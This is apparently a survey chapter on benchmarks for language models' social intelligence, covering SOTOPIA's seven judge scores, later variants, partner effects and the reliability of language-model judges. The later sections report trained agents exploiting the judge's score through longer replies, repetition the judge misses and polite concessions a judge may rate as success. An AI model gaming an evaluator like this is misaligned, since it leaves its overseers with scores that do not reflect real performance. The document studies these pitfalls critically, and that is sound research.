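Suppose the buyer opens at $70, the seller counters with $95 and they settle on $85. Neither has reached their goal, and on price alone they couldn't both have reached it. But the buyer saved $15 on the asking price and the seller sold the chair, so a judge has to decide how far each player succeeded.

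### The seven scores

The judge gives each player seven scores. The examples in the last column are illustrations and don't come from the benchmark.

| Score | Range | What it measures | In the chair sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved the private goal | The buyer gets the price down to $85 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour is natural and fits the character | A shy buyer starts shouting |
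| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the player learned something new and important | The buyer finds out that a leg is cracked |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and the player's reputation got better or worse | An insulting first offer offends the seller |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains and losses | The buyer pays less than the chair is worth |
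| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the player kept secrets and hidden intentions private | The seller admits to hoping for $90 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the player broke social norms or laws | The buyer takes the chair without paying |

The scores for keeping secrets and following rules can only lose a player points, because Zhou and colleagues regard both as the least one should expect.

One event can affect several scores. A lower price raises the buyer's scores for both goal completion and financial benefits, and a seller who reveals the target price may lose points for giving away a secret and also get a worse deal. Other scores hardly apply to some scenarios. There may be little worth learning about a chair, so a low knowledge score doesn't necessarily mean the player did badly.

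### What goes into the overall score

The overall score is the plain average of the seven. GPT-4's results from 2023, in the order believability, goal, knowledge, relationship, financial benefits, secret and social rules, give:

$$\frac{9.28+7.62+3.73+1.94+0.81-0.14-0.07}{7}=\frac{23.17}{7}\approx 3.31$$

Believability supplies 9.28 of the 23.17 points, or 40%. A model can therefore get a respectable overall score by sounding natural, even if it achieves little.

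But that share depends on where each scale has its zero. Zero is the best possible score for secrets and social rules but means "no change" for relationships and money, as *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) points out. *ALSO* (2026) rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them into a training reward. On that scale, GPT-4's nearly perfect scores for secrets and rules contribute the most to its average, and believability's share falls to 17%. The ranking of models stays the same, because all seven ranges are ten points wide and rescaling only moves the zeros.

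The gaps between models are more informative than each score's share of a model's total. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 2.64 points across the seven scores combined. Goal completion accounted for 1.17 points of that lead. Believability accounted for only 0.13 points, or 5%, although it made up 40% of GPT-4's total.

Overall scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the financial score a range of 0 to 10, so the overall score can run from −3.6 to 6.4 instead of the original −4.3 to 5.7. This may only be an error in the description, since the paper refers readers to the original SOTOPIA paper for the judge's instructions. But if the judge did use the new range and gave 5 points for breaking even, an agent that broke even would score 0.71 higher overall,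 which is more than GPT-4's 0.38 lead over GPT-3.5.

Goal scores aren't reliably comparable across papers either, even though they always have the same range. Wang, Chong and colleagues tested a model trained with a method called Sotopia-RL on the 450 tasks and report 8.31 for goals and 3.90 overall. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports 4.79 and 2.30 for the same method on the same number of tasks. The 3.5-point difference in goal scores is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023, and the financial scale can't explain it. Scores are only safe to compare when the models had the same partners, judge and instructions, which usually means within one paper.

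### The 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues had four models play all the tasks with each other. GPT-4 also did the judging, and its goal ratings agreed fairly well with people's. Each score is an average over a model's different partners, and the overall scores follow from the published figures:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b-chat | MPT-30b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
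| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Overall | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best at reaching its goals, but it was no better than the others at keeping secrets. In one episode, a model that was supposed to persuade a close friend to confess revealed its own secret at the start. MPT had the worst goal score but the best secret score, perhaps because a model that contributes little to a conversation is less likely to reveal anything.

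Llama-2-70b-chat did worse than GPT-3.5 with almost every partner, although it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static benchmarks. It often lost track of its character, failed to move the conversation forward or didn't respond to what the other player had said. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had less training on human feedback and real conversations. They take the reversal as a reason to test models interactively. The result is good evidence that reading comprehension doesn't guarantee conversational skill. But those static benchmarks test general language understanding, so the result doesn't show that SOTOPIA would rank models differently from ToMi or SocialIQA.

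Weak partners also lowered the scores of strong models. In one task, two characters try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. GPT-4 asked Llama 2 whether it knew certain people and, when Llama 2 didn't answer, pointed this out. Llama 2 still didn't answer, and both players failed.

### The 20 hard tasks and the human comparison

Having people play 450 tasks would have been expensive, so Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 that were hardest for GPT-4. They measured the difficulty of a task t roughly like this:

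$$d(t)=\max_m\left(\mu_{m,t}+3\sigma_{m,t}\right)-\left(\mu_{\text{GPT-4},t}-3\sigma_{\text{GPT-4},t}\right)$$

Here μ is a model's average score on the task and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. The first term estimates the best result that any model m could get, and the second estimates the worst that GPT-4 could get. Both estimates are kept within the scale.

Suppose the best possible result on each of two tasks is 10. On the first, GPT-4 averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its estimated worst result is 2 and the difficulty is 8. On the second, it averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2, so its estimated worst result is 1 and the difficulty is 9. The second task counts as harder although GPT-4 does better on it on average, so the method selects tasks where GPT-4 is unreliable as well as tasks where it does badly.

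People then played 40 episodes with GPT-4 and 20 with each other, without knowing whether their partner was human. The overall scores again follow from the published figures:

| | Goal completion | Believability | Social rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, playing with people | 4.85 | 9.25 | 0 | 2.59 |
| People, playing with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 | −0.60 | 2.68 |
| People, playing with people | 6.15 | 9.10 | −0.10 | 2.72 |

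People scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher on reaching their goals, and both differences are statistically significant. The overall scores barely reflect this advantage, differing by at most 0.14.

The transcripts suggest that people did better because they bargained harder. A GPT-4 buyer with a target of $454 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any further haggling took the price above the target. People with the same target opened at $400 and often ended up below it. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. The goal score rewards holding out, but whether it shows more social intelligence is debatable, since giving way over a song may be the wiser choice between friends.

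GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are more efficient. This is partly supported by GPT-4's tendency to repeat what the other player had said before answering. But people also had to type their replies, which gave them a good reason to be brief.

This comparison is too small and too selective to show how far GPT-4 was behind people in general. Zhou and colleagues chose the 20 tasks because GPT-4 had trouble with them, and some of its low scores may have been bad luck. Choosing 20 tasks that people find hard might have reversed the result. The other 430 tasks have no human scores.

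Later papers also use a different hard set, which Wang, Chong and colleagues describe as 70 tasks, made up of 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. Presumably the original 20 tasks came from those 14 scenarios, and later researchers included all the pairs. The human scores therefore don't apply to the hard set that most papers now use.

### AgentSense: more people and more to find out

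A SOTOPIA episode has two players with one goal each. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is designed for scenes with several people, several goals and information to uncover. The scenes come from film and television scripts. GPT-4o extracted each character's goals and removed names and places that might let a model recognise the source. This produced 245 templates, each filled with five different casts to make 1,225 scenarios.

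The characters speak in random order for up to 15 turns. Each character then answers yes or no to whether it achieved each of its goals, and the other characters and outside models answer the same questions about it. Mou and colleagues rely mainly on the majority vote of three outside models, because a model may overestimate its own success.

In 363 of the scenarios, at least one character knows something the others don't. The others have to work it out without asking directly, then answer a multiple-choice question about it. The benchmark therefore has an answer key, which SOTOPIA lacks, and tests whether a model learned anything about the other person as well as whether it achieved its own goal. Mou and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, the best model they tested, had room to improve at working out what the other characters knew.

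Mou and colleagues also use the five casts to measure how much a model's scores depend on who is in the scene. For each template, they calculate the standard deviation of the model's scores across the casts, then average it over all templates. A model with a low value on this "profile sensitivity index" does about equally well whichever characters it plays.

Goal completion on AgentSense no longer separates models very well. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports an average of 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 86.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 58.4%, so the benchmark still identifies some weak models. These figures exclude the questions about private information, where the gaps may be larger.

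### Lifelong-SOTOPIA: forty conversations in a row

In SOTOPIA, the characters don't remember any earlier meetings. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had the same two characters go through 40 episodes with a memory of the earlier ones. Some episodes build on each other. For example, a character who has already donated to one charity may be harder to persuade to donate to another.

They compared two kinds of memory: the full text of every earlier episode, and a 200- to 300-word summary of each one. The summaries covered what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the character learned about the other person.

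With the full text, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 got worse at reaching their goals and staying believable as the episodes went on. They mixed up their own identity with the other character's and pursued goals from earlier scenes. GPT-4o declined the most. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed close to perfect throughout.

The believability scores probably exaggerate the decline. Goel and Zhu found that the judge, GPT-4, missed obvious faults late in the chain, so they added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or carrying on after reaching the goal. Each fault deducts 5 of the 10 points, so a character with two faults gets zero, the same as one with eight.

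The near-perfect scores with summaries had a simple explanation, which was that most episodes didn't require any memory. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five that did. In one, a character at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team, having helped that friend in an earlier episode. A human player reminded the friend of the favour and got the answer. These are the models' average goal scores on the five:

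| Model | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with summaries | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with summaries | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 with summaries | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 with summaries | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o without memory | 5.9 |

Goel and Zhu conclude that models are bad at using their memories, but models could also have lost points because the new episodes have sharply opposed goals. The comparison with GPT-4o without memory is less affected by this problem, and it shows that memory added about one point. People still scored high on the same five episodes, so the opposed goals didn't make success impossible. However, five scenarios is a very small sample, and all the models date from 2024.

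### Scores in 2026

Most published results on all 450 original tasks are for older models. With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, Wang, Chong and colleagues report goal scores of 8.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.19 for GPT-4o, 8.09 for o1 and 7.92 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1, got 8.14, so reasoning didn't help here. A model with only 7 billion parameters got 8.78 after training on this kind of score. On the 14 hard scenarios, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99 in the *SocialRL* study. People scored 5.95 to 6.15 in 2023, but with different partners and tasks, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than people.

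*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts scenarios from SOTOPIA for HICO-Bench, which tests the newest models. One scenario has two versions, and in both Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. In the first, she can attend and only wants Leo to look over her slides. In the second, she can't attend, and Leo has to present. Leo doesn't know which version he is in, so he has to find out.

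After the conversation, both players separately write down the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the two plans match and suit both players' private circumstances, and a model checks that the conversation supports them. Kang and colleagues call an episode that passes both checks a verified success. They tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, always with Qwen3-8B as the partner, and also collected the usual seven SOTOPIA scores. These are the results for eight of the models, with overall scores calculated from the seven:

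| Model | Goal completion | Overall | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 4.30 | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 4.41 | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 4.26 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.62 | 4.40 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 4.25 | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 4.26 | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 4.18 | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 3.28 | 20.4% |

GPT-6 Astra is only 0.63 points ahead of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on goal completion, but almost 30 percentage points ahead on verified success. GPT-5.6 Luna has a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash but a far lower rate of verified success. Across all 13 models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of at least 8 failed one or both checks. The overall score is even less useful here because it ranks GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max (which was also the judge) above GPT-6 Astra, mainly because of their higher relationship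 scores.

A failed check doesn't always mean that the tested model failed at its goal, because the partner might write down the wrong plan after a good conversation. But every model had the same partner, so the partner's mistakes are unlikely to explain the large gaps between models. The SOTOPIA ratings seem to have reached a ceiling, at least for everyday arrangements like these, and they miss many plans that wouldn't work.

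### Does the score belong to the model or to the pair?

The *SocialRL* study also shows how much a partner matters. Wang and colleagues tested models on 259 scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a larger collection in the style of SOTOPIA, and report how often each model achieved its goal with different partners:

| Tested model | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
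| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 47.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2% | 44.2% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 38.4% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.0% | 30.3% | 32.1% |

Every model did better with a more capable partner. GPT-5.5 scored 18 points higher with the strongest partner in the table than with the weakest. With the weakest, it scored barely higher than Llama 3.1 8B did with the strongest. A reader who saw only those two results, in separate papers, would think the models were about equally good.

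The models rank in the same order with every partner, though, apart from one tie. Differences between the tested models account for about 84% of the variance in the table, and differences between the partners for about 14%. The partners' share would be larger if the models were more similar, since they range from GPT-5.5 to a model with 4 billion parameters. Still, the table suggests that a ranking is fairly trustworthy if all the models had the same partner, and that a single score means little unless the reader knows which partner was used.

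A weak partner can lower a player's score or raise it. Most SOTOPIA scenarios are basically cooperative, so a partner who can't follow the conversation makes it harder for both players to reach their goals. But in the chair sale, a weak seller might accept $80 straight away, and the buyer would get full marks without any skill. On the hard scenarios, where the goals conflict more, GPT-5.5's goal score ranged from 6.95 to 8.77 depending on which of four models it played with. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-4 and people in 2023.

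Dealing with difficult people is part of social intelligence, so the partner's influence isn't purely noise. GPT-4 responded sensibly when it pointed out that Llama 2 hadn't answered its question. But even a tactful model can't find a mutual friend if its partner never names anyone. Testing each model with several partners, as Wang and colleagues did, at least shows how much of its success remains when it has a bad partner.

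## Language models as judges of social conversation

SOTOPIA's scores are subjective ratings of a conversation transcript. In most published results, a language model provides the ratings because human raters are slow and expensive. A judge that rates conversations inaccurately can distort a ranking even when every model had the same conversation partner. Training models to raise the judge's score makes this problem worse.

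### What the judge reads and writes

The judge receives the scenario, the transcript, both characters' goals and backgrounds, and instructions for each of the seven scores. For each score, it writes a reason and then gives a whole number.

For goal completion, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to restate the character's goal, assess how far the character achieved it, and give a score from 0 to 10. In the antique chair sale, the judge might write that the buyer got $15 off the asking price but missed the $80 target, and give a 7. Another careful reader could write the same reason and give a 4, because the instructions don't specify how many points to give for a near miss. Zhou and colleagues tried describing what each part of the scale means, but this did not improve GPT-4's agreement with people and, if anything, made it slightly worse.

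For the social rules score, GPT-4 and human raters were both asked whether a character broke "moral rules or laws". The human raters also received worked examples, including one in which impolite haggling counts as a minor breach. The published prompt for GPT-4 contains no such examples, which may be one reason GPT-4 was more lenient than people on this score.

### GPT-4 against human raters

To check the language model's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had two crowd workers rate each of about 200 episodes. Only 43 of 235 candidates qualified, and the researchers rejected anyone whose ratings correlated poorly with their own. The human scores therefore come from people who rate conversations much as the researchers do.

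Even these raters often disagreed. Their overall kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.503. The researchers grouped each scale into five bands and used a version of kappa that treats all bands as equally likely:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-\frac{1}{5}}{1-\frac{1}{5}}$$

Here P is how often two raters chose the same band. A kappa of 0.503 means that they did so about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The figure averages seven very different results:

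| Score | GPT-4's correlation with people, models playing | GPT-4's correlation with people, people playing | Kappa between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – | 0.95 |

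The kappa of 0.95 for secrets is less impressive than it looks because most characters reveal nothing, and two raters who both write zero every time will agree almost perfectly. The blank cell probably has a similar cause, since GPT-4 gave every human player a zero for secrets on the hard tasks, and a correlation can't be calculated when the scores don't vary. The human raters did deduct points on those tasks, an average of 0.5 when two people played each other.

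GPT-4 is most reliable as a judge when it scores goal completion. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can stand in for human raters on some scores when it rates models, but only on goal completion when it rates people.

### What a correlation of 0.22 is good for

A correlation of 0.22 means that GPT-4's secret scores account for about 5% of the variation in people's (0.22 squared). It is easier to picture as a choice between two conversations. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the chance that the judge and the human raters would put two random conversations in the same order would be:

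$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This comes to 57% for secrets, barely better than chance, and 75% for goals, where the correlation is 0.71. The 57% is only a rough guide because most secret scores are zero, so they don't follow a bell curve.

The secret score is therefore close to useless for deciding whether a particular character gave something away. An average over hundreds of conversations may still be somewhat informative. Human raters and the GPT-4 judge both found that GPT-3.5 leaked less than GPT-4 and Llama 2. But the human raters deducted at least about twice as many points, so a score near zero from the judge is poor evidence that a model can keep a secret. Searching the transcripts for the secret itself would be a better test.

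### Generous scores, and more generous to some

When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it usually gave the higher score. On secrets and social rules, its scores were often above the whole range that the human raters gave. These are the average scores from 2023:

| Player | Goal: GPT-4 as judge | Goal: people | Believability: GPT-4 as judge | Believability: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 | 9.28 | 7.63 |
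| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 | 9.15 | 6.80 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 5.38 | 4.27 | 8.10 | 4.28 |

People rated only a sample of the episodes, which excluded MPT, the weakest model. Excluding a weak partner should, if anything, have raised the human scores, so it can't explain why they are lower.

A judge that raises every score equally does not change the ranking, but GPT-4 raised scores unequally. It added 0.32 points to its own goal score and 1.26 to GPT-3.5's, which shrank its lead from 2.11 points to 1.17. If GPT-4 simply favoured its own writing, we would expect its lead to grow.

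The judge sometimes gave lower scores than human raters did. On the 20 hard tasks, it gave GPT-4 a goal score of 4.85 when GPT-4 played with people, while human raters gave it 5.25. The human ratings also weakened the finding that people were significantly better than GPT-4 at reaching their goals, because the difference was significant only for the people who played with GPT-4.

### Why a good correlation can hide a wrong ranking

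Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores any fixed amount that the judge adds. Suppose a judge adds exactly one point to every conversation by model A and nothing to those by model B. Its correlation with people would be perfect for each model separately, and it would still put A ahead of B whenever B's real lead was less than one point. In general:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{judge}}=\text{gap}_{\text{people}}+(b_A-b_B)$$

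Here b is the average number of points the judge adds for each model.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to behave like GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged how well each model achieved its goals, it gave the trained model 4.82 and GPT-3.5 4.21. People gave them 3.55 and 4.08. GPT-4 scored the trained model 1.27 points higher than people did, but GPT-3.5 only 0.13 higher, so it put the trained model 0.61 ahead when people had put it 0.53 behind. Yet the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's on the trained model's conversations was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.71 that Zhou and colleagues had reported.

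Each average covers only 28 conversations, so people might not prefer GPT-3.5 in a larger sample. But the judge and the people rated the same conversations, and the judge's generosity varied too much between models to ignore.

A correlation also depends on how much the conversations vary in quality. Zhou and colleagues' sample ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models, and raters can easily agree that a conversation that went badly was worse than one that went well. The correlation would probably be lower among conversations by several strong models, which people now want to compare.

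### Training on the judge's score

The SOTOPIA-π team wanted to improve Mistral-7B, a small open model, without collecting any human conversations. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4 invents new scenarios and goals, using keywords from SocialIQA, Social Chemistry 101 and a third collection of norms.
2. Two copies of GPT-4 play each scenario with ten different pairs of characters.
3. GPT-4 rates how well each character reached its goal, and the researchers keep the best performances.
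4. Mistral learns to imitate them, which is called behaviour cloning.
5. The trained model plays further scenarios with itself, GPT-4 rates these too, and the model learns from its own top 20%. This is self-reinforcement.

The researchers then tested the models on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, always with GPT-3.5 as the partner:

| Model | Goal: GPT-4 as judge | Goal: people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
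| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training raised the model's goal score by 2.46 points in the judge's ratings and by 1.40 in human ratings. The judge rated the final model almost level with GPT-4, while people rated it about a point behind. The correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings also fell, from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the final one.

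The improvement was real, though. The gain of 1.40 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but people also found the final model significantly more believable, better for relationships and less likely to break social rules.

We should expect the difference to grow when conversations are selected by an imperfect score. If the judge mistakenly gives ten equally good conversations slightly different scores, keeping the top two means keeping ones it overrated, and the model then learns whatever they have in common. GPT-4 wrote the examples, selected them and judged the result, so a bias toward its own style could also have contributed. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because the judge inflated GPT-4's own scores less than those of the models that imitated it.

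### Later agents and their judges

Later studies have mostly used one judge for training and another for testing. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to choose between four ways of reasoning, ranging from replying immediately to imagining how several strategies would play out. Each reply was rewarded for the progress it made towards the goal, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, with a deduction for length. The trained models did their most elaborate reasoning early in a conversation and replied more quickly once they had mostly reached their goal.

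Wang, Chong and colleagues, whose SOTOPIA results appear in the previous section, had the model write a strategy before each reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored several possible replies for progress towards the goal. These scores served as the reward unless they were nearly the same, in which case the model was rewarded for following its own strategy.

| | SOTOPIA-π | Wang, Li and colleagues | Wang, Chong and colleagues |
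|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Judge in training | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Judge in testing | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Goal score, all scenarios | 5.07 → 7.62 | 6.71 → 8.60 | 6.74 → 8.78 |
| Goal score, hard scenarios | 3.84 → 5.34 | 5.90 → 7.50 | 5.91 → 7.65 |
| Did people compare it with the untrained model? | Yes, in 28 conversations | No | No |

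Both later models outscored GPT-4o, but neither study had people check that result. Wang, Li and colleagues had three people compare whole conversations by their model with those of three other trained models, and people preferred their model on goals, relationships and money. Wang, Chong and colleagues had three linguistics students jointly pick the best strategy and the best reply for 50 moments in hard conversations. Their full method did best, but it was compared only with other versions of their own training, and a good reply at one moment doesn't guarantee a good conversation.

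Both teams justify using GPT-4o as a judge by citing earlier evidence that its scores correlate well with people's. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on conversations by models not trained on a judge's scores. The correlation fell in SOTOPIA-π, which is better evidence of how a judge treats agents that have had such training.

### Scoring well by writing more or giving way

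Wang, Li and colleagues added the length deduction because early versions of their model wrote longer and longer replies with no better strategy. The judge's score is multiplied by:

$$r_{\text{length}}=\frac{\text{clip}\left(-\frac{l-250}{75},\,-1,\,1\right)+1}{2}$$

Here l is the reply's length in tokens, and "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. A reply of 175 tokens or fewer keeps its full reward, one of 250 keeps half, and one of 325 or more gets none.

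Without this deduction, the Qwen model used 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647, including its reasoning, and its goal score from GPT-4o in self-play fell from 8.95 to 8.64. The extra length had apparently raised scores from the judge used in training but not from the one used in testing, which is a good reason to use two different judges. The result also suggests that length doesn't raise every score from every judge. In the 2023 comparison, people used far fewer words per turn than GPT-4 and still got higher goal scores from the judge.

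Repetition may be harder for a judge to notice. Wang, Chong and colleagues reward replies that differ from the model's previous one, because their model otherwise tended to repeat itself. When they removed this reward, the goal score fell only from 7.63 to 7.59, although the overall score fell by 0.16. In LIFELONG-SOTOPIA, GPT-4 had similar trouble spotting obvious faults.

Politeness is often a real social skill, but the judge's instructions list being "overly polite" as a fault under believability. Even so, the judge hardly lowered GPT-4's believability score for habitually repeating the other player's words, while people rated its believability much lower.

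Training may also have made the SOTOPIA-π model too accommodating. According to human raters, its goal score rose by 1.40 points to 4.29, while that of its partner, GPT-3.5, rose by 2.57 points to 5.55. When GPT-4 played with the same partner, GPT-4 scored higher, 5.25 to 3.64. SOTOPIA-π interprets the partner's gains as a sign that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement that satisfied both. That is plausible, since the untrained model often failed to keep a conversation going, but it doesn't explain why the partner scored higher than the trained model. A model that gave in politely would produce the same pattern, and a judge might mistake the friendly ending for success.

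### Using several judges

Wang, Li and colleagues used three judges to score two versions of their Qwen model, one trained to choose how much to reason and the other trained with GRPO, a standard method.

| Judge | All scenarios: GRPO | All scenarios: adaptive | Hard scenarios: GRPO | Hard scenarios: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 | 8.95 | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.55 | 8.64 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
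| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

All three judges preferred the adaptive version, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge. But the choice of judge changed the scores much more than the choice of training method did. On the hard scenarios, the adaptive model got 7.31 from Claude and 8.58 from Llama. Scores from different judges therefore can't be ranked together. The other two judges didn't score the untrained model or GPT-4o, so this test supports the small difference between the two methods but doesn't check the much larger headline gains.

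A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each rank a pair of conversations as people would 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will match people's ranking 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, such as overrating conversations that end on a friendly note, the majority will still match it only 75% of the time.

Running the same judge more often helps even less with shared errors, because averaging reduces random errors but not a judge's consistent tendency to overrate one kind of agent. Wang, Chong and colleagues made trivial changes to 50 conversations, such as adding a space or replacing one word, and found that the judge's scores for the same conversation had a variance of up to 0.6. This is a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points, which makes any single score unreliable, but random errors of this size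 would shift the average of 900 conversations by less than 0.03 points.

### Checking the outcome instead

Some conversations end in a result that a program can check, such as an agreed price. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their models on two negotiation games not used in training, with GPT-4o as the opponent. In one, the players haggle over the price of an item, and in the other they have to agree on how to divide a sum of money.

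| Model | Haggling: own profit | Haggling: both players' profit | Dividing money: own profit | Dividing money: both players' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.90 | 13.87 | 14.23 | 32.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 16.75 | 23.67 | 34.65 | 76.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 17.94 | 23.96 | 35.71 | 79.23 |

The gain in profit is the best evidence that training on a judge's score can teach a model something useful, because no judge decides the profit. Either kind of training produced most of the gain, and the adaptive method added little. The table also shows that the trained model kept about three quarters of the joint profit in the haggling game, so it hadn't simply learned to give in. When dividing money, it earned more than twice as much as before but still took less than half of the total, probably because it reached more agreements without getting better terms.

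Profit doesn't show whether the buyer insulted the seller while negotiating a good price. Many social goals, such as comforting a friend, have no numerical outcome. To judge those, researchers still need someone to read the conversation, unless they restrict the model to fixed choices, as SocialEval does.

### How large should a human audit be?

People disagree too, and researchers often clean their ratings. SOTOPIA-π discarded about 20% of the rated conversations and collected them again because the two raters had disagreed strongly. It found that raters disagreed more about bad conversations, such as those in which one character suddenly left. The final ratings therefore look more consistent than the raters' first judgments.

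The published results give a rough idea of how many conversations an audit needs. SOTOPIA-π measured a human-rated gain of 1.40 points on 14 scenarios with two conversations each, and the reported test implies a standard error of about 0.68. To detect a difference of half a point between two models, the standard error would need to be about 0.25. If scores varied as much as they did in that study, this would take about 100 scenarios, slightly more than the 90 in SOTOPIA.

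At the $1.50 per rating that the team paid in the United States, having two people rate each of 200 conversations would cost about $600 per model, not counting repeats. Detecting differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points, like those between the best recent agents, would take many times more ratings. For differences that small, a human audit is more useful for checking whether the judge overrates one of the agents than for deciding which agent is better.

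## Branching scripts with fixed choices: SocialEval

To build SocialEval, Chen and colleagues hired screenwriters to write 153 branching scripts, which they call world trees. The model plays the protagonist and usually chooses between two lines at the end of each scene, or episode. The scripts mark every ending in advance as a success or a failure, so SocialEval doesn't need a judge.

An average script has six characters and about 100 exchanges of dialogue, and took about 12 hours and $40 to make. The screenwriters took ideas from interactive videos on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili.

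### The bullying script

Ming Qin has just started middle school. Three bullies corner him in a toilet stall and demand money, and his goal is to escape the bullying safely. He has two options:

- He can hand over all his money and beg them to let him go. The bullies then leave him alone for the time being.
- He can tell them that he is calling the teacher and won't back down. The bullies feel humiliated, beat him and take the money anyway.

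If he gives in, he can then tell a teacher he trusts, ask his father to let him move away, or gather his friends for revenge. In one ending the police stop the bullying, which clearly meets his goal. In others he responds to violence with violence or makes a large sacrifice to move away.

The screenwriter decided how the bullies would react. Real bullies might well run off when someone mentions a teacher, so a sensible person could pick the line that mentions one and fail. Reviewers checked that each plot was logical and agreed with each other 95% of the time, but a different plot could have been just as logical.

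Chen and colleagues describe a script as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices:

$$s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=R(s_{t+1})\in\{0,1\}$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the current scene (the state), a<sub>t</sub> is the line the model picks (the action), and T is the transition rule that gives the next scene. The reward r is 1 if the new scene is an ending in which the protagonist succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The same choices always lead to the same ending, whereas a partner in SOTOPIA can respond differently each time.

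The prompt gives the model its character's goal and private information, facts about the other characters, and the dialogue so far. The model then has to pick the line most likely to achieve the goal. Like the ToMBench team, the researchers shuffled the options and took the model's most frequent choice, using three shuffles for SocialEval.

### Seven kinds of situation

The scripts differ in how the protagonist treats their own interests and other people's. The protagonist can pursue, balance or give up each, which makes nine combinations. Chen and colleagues dropped two, chitchat (which has no clear goal) and withdrawal (which is rare).

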